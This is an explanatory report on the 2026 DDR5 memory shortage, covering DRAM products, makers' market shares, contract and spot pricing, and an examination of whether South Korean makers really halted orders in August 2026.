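# The DDR5 shortage of August 2026 and reports of halted orders at South Korean memory makers

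## Memory chips, their makers and how they are sold

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the fast working memory of computers and phones. Running programs keep their instructions and data there because a processor can read DRAM far faster than it can read a storage drive. DDR5 is the current standard for main memory in PCs and servers. During 2026, buyers wanted more DRAM than makers could produce, and reports circulated that some South Korean makers had temporarily stopped taking new orders. The two large South Korean makers collect about two thirds of the world's DRAM revenue, so a real halt by them would affect almost everyone who builds computers. It is harder to say what counts as a halt, because most memory is sold under private contracts at prices that outsiders can only estimate.

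### The kinds of memory

A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, with one transistor as the switch, and loses its contents when the power is cut. DDR stands for "double data rate" because, as Samsung explains in its product guide, the chip sends data twice per clock cycle, on both the rising and the falling edge of the signal. The digit marks the generation. DDR4 and DDR5 modules need different slots and use different signals, so a PC owner who cannot find DDR5 cannot use older memory instead.

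Other products use the same basic cell. LPDDR is a low-power version for phones and thin laptops, and graphics memory (GDDR) supplies data to the processor on a graphics card. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside an AI processor, with a very wide connection that can carry far more data per second than a DDR5 module can. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) pointed out that HBM and DDR5 compete for the same production capacity. Each bit of HBM takes up roughly three times as much of that capacity as a bit of DDR5.

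Unlike DRAM, NAND flash holds its charge without power, so it is used for storage in memory cards, phones and solid-state drives (SSDs), including the enterprise SSDs built for data centers. Lockwood, in online notes on the shortage, rejects the claim in some accounts that HBM is also to blame for the scarcity of flash, because a factory cannot process flash wafers and DRAM wafers on the same equipment. Samsung and SK hynix, however, make both DRAM and flash. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위*, gave them the two largest shares of flash revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 28% for Samsung and 19% for SK hynix.

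### One chip, two kinds of module

DRAM chips have to be soldered onto a small circuit board, called a module, before they can be plugged into a computer. Desktop PCs take a plain module called a UDIMM, and many laptops take a shorter one, the SODIMM. Most servers take the RDIMM, or registered module, which has an extra chip, the register, between the processor's memory controller and the DRAM. The register receives the controller's commands and passes them on as a clean, strong signal, so the controller can work with many more DRAM chips than it could drive by itself. Samsung's largest DDR5 UDIMM holds 48 gigabytes, and its largest RDIMM holds 256.

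Both modules use the same kind of memory chip. According to the *complete guide to ddr5 chipsets* from Rambus, which sells register chips, each module has DDR5 DRAM, a power regulator and a small chip that identifies the module to the computer, and the server version adds the register and more temperature sensors. ServeTheHome's *Why DDR5 is Absolutely Necessary in Modern Servers* compares Micron's two versions and shows the same shared and added parts.

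Finished server and PC modules are not interchangeable. Servers supply their modules with 12 volts and PCs supply 5, and the notch in the module's edge is in a different place on each type to prevent anyone from inserting the wrong one. A data center therefore can't use desktop modules, however many are in stock. PC and server buyers compete earlier, when the maker decides what to build from its chips.

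Server memory also uses more DRAM than desktop memory for the same usable capacity. According to ServeTheHome, a typical DDR5 RDIMM has an 80-bit data path, with 64 bits for data and 16 for the codes that detect and correct errors. Ordinary desktop modules lack those 16 extra bits. Supplying a gigabyte of usable memory to a server instead of a desktop therefore takes about 1.25 gigabytes of DRAM.

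### The makers

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, Micron of the United States, and CXMT of China earn nearly all DRAM revenue. The table shows their shares of worldwide revenue according to the research firm Counterpoint Research. The figures up to the second quarter of 2026 come from its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and those for the third quarter come from 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's November release.

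| Maker | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| SK hynix | 33% | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron | 26% | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | 5% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

TrendForce's own count for the third quarter was almost the same. Its press release, published by TechPowerUp as *Global DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 24.5% QoQ in 3Q26*, put Samsung at 37.8%, SK hynix at 28.7% and Micron at 20.6% of the quarter's $192.6 billion in DRAM revenue.

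These are shares of revenue, not chips, and the difference is considerable in a year of steep price rises. SK hynix lost four percentage points in the second quarter and regained them in the third. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* attributes the company's slow price growth in the second quarter to the structure of its long-term contracts. In the third quarter, SK hynix charged cloud companies substantially more, according to the release on TechPowerUp. Its share could have fallen and recovered without much change in its factories' output.

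The order is different in HBM, where Counterpoint gave SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, and did not list CXMT. CXMT, the fourth supplier, is growing quickly in ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) covers the first half-year results that the company published after its stock market listing. TrendForce also found that CXMT now earns more from servers than from mobile devices, for the first time, so its growth may not relieve PC and phone makers first.

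Much smaller firms, such as Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond, rank behind these four and benefit from demand for the older DDR4 and DDR3. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) describes them as picking up demand that the large makers no longer fully serve. Nanya's second-quarter revenue was 2.6 billion dollars, compared with Samsung's 61 billion.

### From wafer to shop

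A factory makes many DDR5 chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers per month. The maker tests each finished wafer, cuts it into chips and packages the good ones. A common DDR5 chip holds 16 gigabits, which is 2 gigabytes, so eight of them make a 16-gigabyte desktop module.

The next step depends on the customer. For a hyperscaler, an operator of very large data centers such as Amazon or Microsoft, the chip maker usually mounts the chips on RDIMMs itself and delivers the modules to the customer or to the firm that assembles its servers. PC companies also buy directly from the chip makers under contract, and the memory reaches shops inside finished computers.

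Memory modules sold at retail usually come from module makers such as Kingston or ADATA, which buy chips, assemble and test the modules, and sell them under their own brands through distributors and retailers. The largest module makers negotiate directly with the chip makers. Others depend partly on brokers, agents and distributors, who form what DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* calls a secondary market. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, estimates that only 5 to 10% of DRAM output goes to the spot market, mainly to module makers. The estimate is undated, but it counts output in two-gigabit chips, which hold far less than current chips, so it may be many years old.

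The spot market's small share of memory output helps to explain why shops can run short so suddenly. Suppose the spot market receives 5% of all output and contract customers receive the rest. If contract customers then took another 2% of all output, their supply would grow by only about 2%, but the spot market would lose two fifths of its supply.

### Quotes, contracts and spot sales

A large purchase starts with a request for a quote. The buyer names the parts, the quantity and the delivery dates, and the maker replies with a price and the volume it is willing to supply. When prices are rising, the maker has good reason to delay its reply, because next month's price may be higher. According to a summary in TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report*, for example, Samsung and Micron had issued quotes for second-quarter phone memory by early May 2026, a month into the quarter, but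 SK hynix and CXMT had given only tentative prices. A buyer without a firm price may well say that the supplier is not taking orders, when the supplier may only be negotiating.

The contract price is the confidential price that a buyer and a maker agree on for a set quantity over a set period, which may be a month, a quarter or longer. DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center* explains that the price varies with the customer relationship, the volume and the state of the market, so the service surveys buyers and makers and publishes only a high, a low and an average. It leaves out special deals with a small group of strategic customers. Published contract prices are therefore estimates, and they may miss some of the most important agreements in the market.

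Spot prices are easier to observe. They apply to chips for immediate delivery, and DRAMeXchange updates them three times a day, mostly from actual transactions. In a shortage, the spot price is normally above the contract price, because buyers whose contracts don't cover their needs, or who have none, bid for the remaining chips. In a glut, it falls below the contract price as sellers clear their stocks, sometimes at a loss. But the two markets can also move differently, as in May 2026, when TrendForce was revising its contract prices upward while describing the spot market as sluggish. A fall in the spot price alone is therefore weak evidence that a shortage is over, particularly if the spot market handles only a small share of output.

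When orders exceed output, a memory maker divides its supply among its customers, which the trade calls allocation. Price is only one factor in who gets what. TrendForce's *PC DRAM 1Q26* (2026) reports that at the start of the year makers moved capacity from PC memory to more profitable server memory, favored strategic PC companies according to their size, and limited supply to module makers. Cloud companies accepted higher prices to secure supply, and other customers had to follow to keep their allocation, according to a TrendForce analysis that I-Connect007 published.

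The fill rate is the share of an order that the customer receives. A PC company that orders 100,000 modules and receives 60,000 has a fill rate of 60%. Customers who expect a low fill rate have a reason to order more than they need, or to place the same order with two suppliers, so a maker's orders can exceed real demand during a shortage. A low fill rate differs from a halt because the maker is still accepting orders and shipping goods, only fewer than the customer asked for.

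Large buyers try to avoid this uncertainty through long-term agreements, which reserve a volume of memory for a year or more. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that these agreements are becoming more common and make large buyers less dependent on the spot market. The agreements can be expensive to enter. Lockwood quotes Khein-Seng Pua, head of Phison, a Taiwanese company that designs the controller chips in SSDs, as saying that memory factories wanted three years of payment in advance.

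An agreement may also cap the price. According to TrendForce's December release on TechPowerUp, nearly half of all purchase volumes in the fourth quarter of 2026 are under such caps, which leaves buyers without one more exposed to any further increase. Buyers with agreements still compete for the remaining supply. North American cloud companies finished negotiating theirs and then ordered more RDIMMs, and TrendForce names these additional orders as the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

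### Why a new factory takes years

High prices are slow to bring more supply in this industry. A maker has to construct a building with clean rooms, install the production machines, and then run trial wafers until enough of the chips on each one work. It also has to commit the money years before it knows what memory will sell for. Lockwood notes that the makers declined to build new capacity after the glut that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, so they lacked it when demand from AI data centers rose.

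There are quicker ways to get more memory, within limits. Makers can move to a finer manufacturing process, which fits more bits on each wafer. They can also replace flash production with DRAM in the same building, although, consistent with Lockwood's point about equipment, they need different machines. *High Server DRAM Demand Drives Expansion by Major Suppliers* (TrendForce, 2025) reports that Samsung was making this switch in late 2025. In January 2026, TrendForce reported that Micron planned to buy an existing factory from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC, and expected the purchase to add to DRAM supply only in 2027.

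Entirely new plants will take longer. According to *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a review of company plans by the hardware blog Borecraft, SK hynix's M15X factory will start at 10,000 wafers a month, Micron's first new plant in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest, and Samsung's P5 will follow in 2028. Counterpoint similarly expected in November that most of the major new factories would not begin production until 2028, 凤凰网 reported.

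## Reports that South Korean makers stopped taking orders

The claim that some South Korean memory makers stopped taking orders in August 2026 goes back to a sentence that TechSpot, a technology news site, published in November 2025. The August halt is undocumented, and the reports from that month concern advance sales of memory that the makers will produce in 2027. Samsung and SK hynix could plausibly have turned some orders away, since so little new capacity was on the way that they had to divide a limited output among their customers throughout 2026.

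### The TechSpot report and its date

TechSpot wrote that DDR5 chips were so scarce that "some South Korean manufacturers have halted new orders until later this month." It didn't name the manufacturers or cite a source for the halt. "Some" could mean Samsung, SK hynix or both, or smaller firms that assemble modules. The article mentions SK hynix elsewhere, but only to say that it had sold all its DRAM, flash and HBM into the following year. The sentence about the halt covers only DDR5. The next sentence reports price increases for RDIMMs and enterprise SSDs but doesn't mention a halt in sales.

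The prices in TechSpot's article on the halted orders show that it was published in early November 2025. The article gave daily high spot prices from a little over a week earlier: $28 for a 16-gigabit DDR4 chip and $20 for the DDR5 equivalent. *DRAM prices soar as hyperscalers pay 50% more for only partial orders* (Knight, 2025), written for the same site in late October 2025, gave the same two figures, taken from DRAMeXchange.

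The same type of DDR5 chip reached a high of $24 on November 4, according to *DRAM 'Panic Buying'... Samsung Also Postpones Price Negotiations* in the South Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily. TechSpot's latest figure was already $33, so its article probably came out a few days after November 4, and "later this month" meant later in November 2025.

Other articles are consistent with this date. TechSpot reported that DRAM contract prices rose 171.8% year over year in the third quarter of 2025, faster than gold. Readers of the technology forum Slashdot were discussing the same figure on November 5, under the heading *DRAM Costs Surge Past Gold as AI Demand Strains Supply*. Ngo (2026), in *Computer memory DRAM prices surge faster than gold*, credited TechSpot with the gold comparison on January 8, seven months before the supposed August halt.

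The mistake is easy to make because the article says "later this month", which seems current in a copy without a date. Old pages can also show newer dates. TweakTown's *DDR5 memory costs double as DRAM prices surge by 171.8%*, which covers the same news, includes a box of retail prices that the site last updated in June 2026. TechSpot's sentence is not evidence of a separate halt in August 2026, but one remains possible, since makers write to their customers privately and the Korean trade press may have picked up such a notice.

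### How a pause in quotes became a halt in orders

The events behind the sentence began a month earlier. On October 8, TrendForce's *Korea, U.S. DRAM Giants Reportedly Halt Pricing for a Week* (2025) relayed a report from the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese business newspaper, that Korean and American chipmakers had suspended new quotes to enterprise customers for a week. ADATA and Team Group, two large Taiwanese module makers, also stopped quoting, for the first time since 2017. According to TrendForce, ADATA extended its suspension to mid-October, explaining that DRAM was severely short and that it needed to manage its stock and rethink how it divided supply among customers.

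On November 3 the Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes published an exclusive by Han, *Samsung delays DDR5 contract pricing to mid-November as spot prices triple*. Its industry sources said that Samsung had been the first to halt DDR5 contract pricing. PC Gamer, citing the same report, said that SK hynix and Micron were also not giving customers firm prices. It also said that DDR prices had jumped 25% in a week after Samsung delayed its quotes and told customers how little stock it had.

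TrendForce's account from the same day carries more weight, because the firm surveys buyers and makers itself. *DRAM Quotes Reportedly Shift to Monthly as Samsung Largely Halts Contracts* (2025) still describes the mid-November date as a market rumor. The firm itself observed that Samsung had largely stopped making contract offers while other suppliers waited. Some suppliers still quoted prices, mostly without pursuing a sale, and the industry closed very few deals in October. Makers had also begun to quote monthly instead of quarterly. TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%.

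The closest thing to confirmation from South Korea came two days later, when an unnamed industry insider acknowledged to The Asia Business Daily that makers had delayed some negotiations. The insider could not say how extensive the delays were because each company buys DRAM on different terms. According to the newspaper, the makers wanted to watch the market and then settle on higher contract prices. A representative of the parts and equipment industry described a longer-lasting change, saying that memory companies were cutting back the stock they used to keep for customers to buy on demand and steering those customers toward contracts of several months. Anyone who needed chips at once had to buy them on the spot market, which pushed the spot price up further.

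In these accounts, makers postpone prices and reduce the stock they sell on demand, but do not stop taking orders. The stronger wording appeared as other sites retold the story. According to TweakTown, the Commercial Times had reported that Korean manufacturers were giving no quotes and were "completely out of stock." Wccftech wrote that companies had "stopped taking more DDR orders," but supported this in the next sentence with DigiTimes' report that Samsung had halted contract pricing. TechSpot's sentence has the same elements: depleted stocks, South Korean makers and a return later in the month. It probably describes the same postponed negotiations, but TechSpot cites no source, so this can't be proved.

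Other details changed in the retelling. In late October Tom's Hardware reported that module makers were preparing to run out of stock by the end of the quarter. Knight credited Tom's Hardware but wrote "memory makers," which attributes the problem to the chip factories instead of their customers. Tom's Hardware itself put the price of a 16-gigabyte DDR5 module at about $13, but that must have been the price of a single 16-gigabit chip. Such a module needs eight of these chips, and each was selling for as much as $20 on the spot market at the time. With errors this large in the coverage, readers can't conclude much from whether an unsourced sentence uses "halted pricing" or "halted orders."

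Samsung's pause was also short. On November 14, Reuters reported that the company had raised the prices of some memory chips by as much as 60% since September, according to TrendForce (2025). Samsung was therefore quoting prices again at about the time the rumors had predicted.

### What unnamed sources can show

Nearly all of this information came from people the newspapers called industry or supply-chain sources. Many such people in Taiwan work for companies that buy memory from the Korean makers or trade in it. A purchasing manager knows whether Samsung quoted them a price, but can't see what Samsung is offering Amazon, how many wafers its factories are processing, or whether it is holding chips back to sell next month. Accounts from these sources are therefore good evidence that many buyers could not get a price, but poor evidence that a maker had refused all orders, and even poorer evidence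 of its reasons.

These six articles rest on two pieces of original reporting, so their number adds less support than it seems to. Wccftech and PC Gamer drew on the same DigiTimes exclusive. TweakTown and Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices skyrocket 171% year-over-year, outpacing the rate of gold price increases* drew on one story in the Commercial Times, and TechSpot and Slashdot repeated that story's main figure. TrendForce's observations and the insider in Seoul are more useful support because they don't depend entirely on either report.

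Many of the people who talk about a shortage also profit from one. The makers can charge more, and according to The Asia Business Daily, some analysts thought the pause would help them shift sales toward long contracts with global companies that can afford high prices. Shareholders gained within hours of the DigiTimes report. Refinitiv's *US memory chip makers' shares rise* records that Micron rose 4.5% on the news before the market opened. SanDisk rose 6.6%, and Seagate and Western Digital also rose, although none of those three makes DRAM.

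Module makers' interests are more mixed, because they have to pay more for chips but any stock they bought earlier becomes more valuable. ADATA's chairman, Simon Chen, predicted a major memory boom and a severe shortage in the same week that his company declined to quote prices. Some of the news sites also have a small financial interest. TweakTown advised readers considering an upgrade to buy immediately, on a page with retail links that earn it a commission.

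Reports of a shortage can also make it worse. The Asia Business Daily described companies rushing to buy before prices rose again, including small AI developers with little capital. Ahn Ki-hyun, executive director of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association, told the newspaper that buyers already considered the October contract price of $7 expensive. He thought anyone paying close to $30 probably had an urgent need or was panicking. If he was right, some of the demand that autumn was panic buying.

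The reports may still be true. TrendForce found that very few deals had closed, and buyers, who lose money when a shortage drives up prices, described the same difficulty. But many people would have passed on an exaggerated version of the story, and few had a reason to correct it.

### Four meanings of a halted order

A buyer who hears that a supplier has "stopped taking orders" needs to know whether it has stopped quoting prices, accepting new customers, selling anything beyond existing allocations, or producing memory.

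If the maker is only declining to quote, as Samsung did in the autumn of 2025, a customer with a contract can usually expect deliveries to continue until the agreed period ends. But the customer has no price for the next period, so it can't place a firm order. It can wait for a quote, which will probably be higher, or buy now at a higher price on the spot market. A large company with some weeks of stock may hardly notice. A PC maker with little stock may have to change its production schedule, as the insider in The Asia Business Daily warned.

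A Japanese electronics distributor began refusing new customers in the autumn of 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*. Such a refusal doesn't change the position of existing customers, but a company building its first servers has to find another distributor or go to a broker. Offering the distributor a higher price may not help, because it is protecting customers it already can't supply in full.

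When a maker sells nothing beyond existing allocations, even its established customers can run short if their needs grow. Suppose a server company has been promised 10,000 modules a month and wins a contract that requires 12,000. The maker will keep delivering the 10,000 but can supply the other 2,000 only by taking chips from another customer. Tom's Hardware described a similar situation in October 2025, when hyperscalers had secured fixed allocations and suppliers sent lower-priority customers to the spot market or told them to wait for capacity in 2026. This would have felt much like a halt to those customers, even though the factories were selling everything they made.

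An end to production is the most serious case, since the buyer must find remaining stock or redesign its product around a different part. DDR4 was approaching that point in late 2025, when TrendForce reported that the large suppliers were speeding up its phase-out and shifting its capacity to HBM and DDR5. DDR5 was not being phased out. Wallace Kou, chief executive of Silicon Motion, which designs flash storage controllers, said at the time that DRAM makers were directing their investment toward DDR5 and HBM.

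Memory makers can discontinue individual products while still producing the chips. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would end its Crucial consumer memory brand after 29 years to concentrate on large AI customers, Ngo reported. Ubergizmo's *Samsung Offloads DDR5 Module Output To Shield PC Market From AI Shortages* (2026) likewise describes a change involving modules, which a company assembles from finished chips.

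TechSpot's wording best fits a pause in price quotes. The halt was due to end later that month, and a maker can delay quoting prices for two or three weeks without much difficulty. Allocations usually last at least a quarter, and a maker that discontinues a type of chip doesn't plan to bring it back two weeks later.

### How much of their orders buyers received

Makers kept taking and shipping orders during the weeks when quotes were scarce. Knight, citing DigiTimes' sources, reported that large cloud companies in the United States and China had accepted fourth-quarter contract price increases of up to 50% but were still receiving only about 70% of the server memory they ordered. Tom's Hardware reported that smaller computer makers, and the distributors and resellers that supply everyone else, were receiving 35 to 40% of their orders. TechSpot put the figure for computer makers at 30 to 40%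 in November.

The difference shows who had priority, but not precisely how short each group was, because some customers inflate their orders in a shortage. Suppose a small PC company needs 1,000 modules, orders that many and receives 400. Next time it orders 2,500, hoping that 40% will arrive. If the supplier sends 400 again, the company's fill rate drops from 40% to 16%, even though it received the same amount of memory. Smaller buyers may have had lower fill rates partly because they padded their orders more.

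A fill rate could be meaningless for the very largest customers, because an open-ended order has no set quantity to measure deliveries against. In October 2025 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked Micron for such orders, offering to take as much memory as it could deliver at any price, according to a Reuters account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Their willingness to pay any price also helps to explain why a maker would hesitate to quote a fixed price to anyone else that month.

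According to the same account, executives from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent visited Samsung and SK hynix in October and November to lobby for a larger allocation. "Everyone is begging for supply," one of Reuters' sources said. The visits took place in the same weeks as the supposed halt in orders, which suggests that the two makers were still deciding who would get the memory and had not turned away every customer.

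These fill rates are from autumn 2025 and can't be used to describe summer 2026. By that summer, many large customers had signed long-term agreements. A customer may receive all of its reserved volume and still have far less than it wants, so even a fill rate of 100% would not prove that memory was plentiful.

### July and August 2026

The reports from the summer of 2026 are mostly about the following year. On July 29, Uko (2026) reported in *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* that the chief executive of Apacer, a Taiwanese module maker, had forecast that supply to companies like his could fall by that much in 2027. This source is at least named, but he has an interest in predicting a shortage, because Apacer had built up $383 million worth of memory that would gain value if the shortage worsened. However, Apacer was also raising another $124 million to secure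 supply and stood to lose money on those purchases if chips became plentiful, so its spending is better evidence than the forecast that it expected to run short of chips.

On August 4, DigiTimes published *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026), which cited industry sources who said that manufacturers had already completed much of their negotiations over the allocation of 2027 capacity. This is a weaker claim than the headline's "sold out", since some capacity may still have been available to later buyers. Two days later, GamingBolt's *RAM, SSDs to Face “Significantly Reduced” Supply Throughout 2027* repeated only the stronger claim, reporting that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were completely sold out for 2027, though the site labeled the story a rumor.

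The weaker claim is quite believable. A maker can estimate next year's output, subtract what it has promised under long-term agreements and divide the rest among its main customers well before the year begins. A company that first asked about 2027 in August could easily have heard that little or nothing was left, and could fairly have told a reporter that the maker was no longer taking orders. The maker would, however, have been selling its output faster than usual. The negotiations also concerned chips not yet made, so they are little evidence of whether a buyer could still order in August for delivery in September.

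Long contracts had been taking a growing part of the supply for some time. Slashdot's summary from November 2025 mentions companies with four-year supply contracts with Samsung and SK hynix. PC makers later sought agreements of their own, but Wccftech, relaying the South Korean business news site Chosun Biz, reported that ASUS, HP and Dell were approaching the two Korean makers directly and struggling to get allocations. These companies were existing customers that could not get enough memory, which is closer to a refusal to sell beyond existing allocations than to a general halt.

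Sales figures for the third quarter of 2026 are also evidence against a general halt in August. TrendForce attributes a rise in contract prices to additional RDIMM orders that came in that quarter, and the industry's DRAM revenue grew by 24.5%. Higher prices could account for much of that growth, but the growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that makers had stopped doing business with their largest customers.

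A shorter and narrower stop would not show up in such figures. If Samsung or SK hynix had declined new DDR5 orders from module makers and distributors for two or three weeks in August, quarterly revenue would barely have changed, because these customers take a small share of output and the memory makers could have sold the same chips to others. Confirming such a stop would require a dated notice from one of the memory makers, or an account from a named buyer whose order was refused that month.

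## DDR5 price records

DDR5 prices reached records in German and American shops in August 2026, at roughly five times their level of a year earlier, and American prices were still rising in November. The contract price of a DDR5 chip also rose more than fivefold in the eleven months to September, although the quarterly increases have been much smaller since the summer. Buyers clearly wanted more DDR5 than the makers supplied, but record prices can't confirm that a South Korean maker turned customers away, because a refused order has no price.

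### Contract prices

TrendForce publishes its contract price research mostly as forecasts of quarterly percentage changes. The forecasts usually cover conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, so they include DDR4 and phone memory as well as DDR5. By late November 2025, TrendForce had again raised its forecast for the fourth quarter, from a rise of 18–23% to one of 45–50%. Evertiq (2026) reported in February that TrendForce predicted a further rise of 90–95% for the first quarter of 2026. If both forecasts were right, prices almost tripled in half a year.

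*Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reports that by the end of June the shortage had spread from HBM and premium products to almost every kind of memory. Prices were already so high, however, that smaller percentage increases seemed likely. TrendForce forecast price increases of 13–18% for the third quarter (TechNews, *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂*, 2026) and 10–15% for the fourth (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026).

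In dollars, the increases are still large. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing figures from Fortune, puts the contract price of one 16-gigabit DDR5 chip at $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. A 15% increase on $48 is $7.20, not far below the chip's full price eleven months earlier. DDR4 is no cheaper per gigabit. DRAMeXchange's October price for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip was a record $27.50, or $3.44 per gigabit, while the DDR5 chip cost $3.00 per gigabit in September.

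### Spot prices

Spot trading was subdued in June because buyers were unwilling to follow sellers' higher quotes, according to a TrendForce update relayed by Read in *Memory Spot Price Update*. But on July 21, Han (2026) reported record spot prices for finished DDR5 modules in *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*. Industry sources attributed the records to AI and server customers absorbing the available supply.

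TrendForce's average spot price for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 0.33% on August 6, according to 东方财富网's *机构：DDR5 16Gb (2Gx8) 4800/5600现货均价较上日上涨0.33%* (2026), a bulletin on a Chinese financial site. A second bulletin, 东方财富网's *机构：DDR5 16Gb (2Gx8) 4800/5600现货均价较上日上涨0.16%* (2026), reports a 0.16% rise on October 23. If those daily rates held for a month of 21 trading days, the price would rise about 7% and 3%, respectively. Two days are too few to establish a trend, and the bulletins give no price in dollars, so they can't show whether the chip set a price record in August.

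### Retail prices

The German hardware site 3DCenter publishes an index that compares German retail prices for a group of DDR5 kits (sets of matching modules) with those in July 2025. *DDR5 RAM Prices Hit New Record In August 2026* (Max, 2026) gives the index as 419% in June, 445% in July and 486% in August.

DDR5 prices in August 2026 were 486% of their July 2025 baseline, or roughly 4.9 times as high, which is an increase of 386%. Max's article gives this figure correctly, but its headline wrongly puts prices at 486% above the baseline. The monthly increase of 9.2% that Max reports fits the article's figure, since 486 is 9.2% more than 445. 青山 (2026), in *AI挤压产能！DDR5内存套条均价一年涨5倍*, also describes August prices as nearly five times the baseline. Niederste-Berg (2026), in *Noch kein Ende in Sicht*, made the same mistake as Max's headline, writing that prices had risen *by* up to 486%.

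The two ways of counting are easy to confuse because another German series does start at zero. *Speicherpreise im Check*, by Günsch for the website ComputerBase, charts the percentage increase in prices since mid-September 2025. It also shows new highs in mid-August.

In 3DCenter's most striking example, the price of a fast 64-gigabyte kit of two 32-gigabyte modules rose sixfold, from €181 in July 2025 to €1,093 in August 2026. According to 青山, the kit's price rose 28% between July and August 2026, while prices for mainstream 32-gigabyte kits did not change. The August record therefore came mainly from the larger kits. 青山 credits its figures to the price comparison site Geizhals instead of 3DCenter, but they are identical to 3DCenter's, so the two articles probably describe the same survey.

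In the United States, Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* listed $392 on August 17 as the best price for 32 gigabytes of DDR5-6000, a popular speed for gaming PCs. The lowest price the site had recorded was $72. A week later the price passed $400, according to Tom's Hardware's *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $400*, and by October 14 it was $449.97 (Warwick, 2026, *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450*).

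Average prices are considerably higher than these best prices. Tom's Hardware used averages from PCPartPicker, a site that tracks American component prices, and found that the same size and speed of kit had gone from $108 in August 2025 to $572 in August 2026. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit averaged about $675 by November 29 and was still getting more expensive. That is about 18% above the August average, though Pritchard's figure may cover other speeds. Comparing it with the $400 best price would give a false increase of nearly 70%.

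The German and American figures are consistent. The six American averages rose to between 4.6 and 5.9 times their level a year earlier, and the German kits for which 青山 gives both prices rose to between 4.7 and 6.0 times. The Tom's Hardware headline rounds 485%, the largest increase in its table of averages, up to 500%.

| Price | Starting point | August 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, 16-gigabit DDR5 chip (TechRadar) | $8.70, October 2025 | – | $48, September |
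| German retail index (Max) | 100%, July 2025 | 486% | 486%, August |
| German 64 GB kit (Max) | €181, July 2025 | €1,093 | €1,093, August |
| US best price, 32 GB kit (Tom's Hardware, Warwick) | $72, lowest ever | about $400 | $449.97, October |
| US average, 32 GB kit (Tom's Hardware, Pritchard) | $108, August 2025 | $572 | about $675, November |

The German series very likely rose further after August. In mid-September, MPAK (2026) reported in *За прошедший месяц DDR5 выросла в цене сильнее всего за этот год*, on the Russian site iXBT, that DDR5 prices had risen more over the previous month than in any earlier month of the year.

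Retail prices may also rise to catch up with contract prices. A 32-gigabyte kit contains sixteen 16-gigabit chips, which would cost $768 at September's contract price of $48 each. That is more than the average US retail price of a kit, even in November. Module makers and shops can charge less while they sell memory made from chips they bought earlier, but they will have to replace that stock. Alternatively, many module makers may pay less than the published contract price.

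Charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire show that memory cost as much per unit in August 2026 as it had in 2007, according to TechSpot's *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026).

### The average price of all DRAM

Counterpoint Research reported in November that worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by about 4%. Revenue was therefore 4.69 times as high and shipments about 1.04 times as high, which suggests that the average price was about 4.5 times as high as the year before (4.69 ÷ 1.04).

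That calculation is wrong because the two growth rates cover different periods. Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) makes clear that Counterpoint counts shipments in bits, which is the right unit. But the 4% is growth over the previous quarter, not the year, as 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), a Chinese bulletin on the same release, states.

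Shipment growth over a full year is probably higher than 4%. In Counterpoint's data on flash memory, for example, shipments grew 6% over the quarter but 14% over the year (Choi, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, 2026). If DRAM shipments also grew 14% over the year, the average price rose to 4.1 times its earlier level; if they grew 20%, it rose to 3.9 times. "Roughly four times" is therefore a safer estimate than 4.5. The revenue figure looks sound, since TrendForce's totals show almost the same growth, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (TelecomLead, *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025*, 2025) to $192.6 billion a year later.

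Dividing TrendForce's third-quarter revenue growth, a factor of 1.245, by Counterpoint's 1.04 gives an average price increase of about 20% for the quarter. This is slightly more than TrendForce forecast in July, and it matches Barclays data cited by TechRadar, in which DDR5 contract prices rose 20% over three months.

It does not match the much higher estimates that TrendForce passed on from press reports in October. These put the increase in contract prices at about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). If all DRAM prices had risen 40% while shipments grew, revenue would have risen by more than 40%, so the 40% figure can only describe part of the market, perhaps the customers without long-term agreements.

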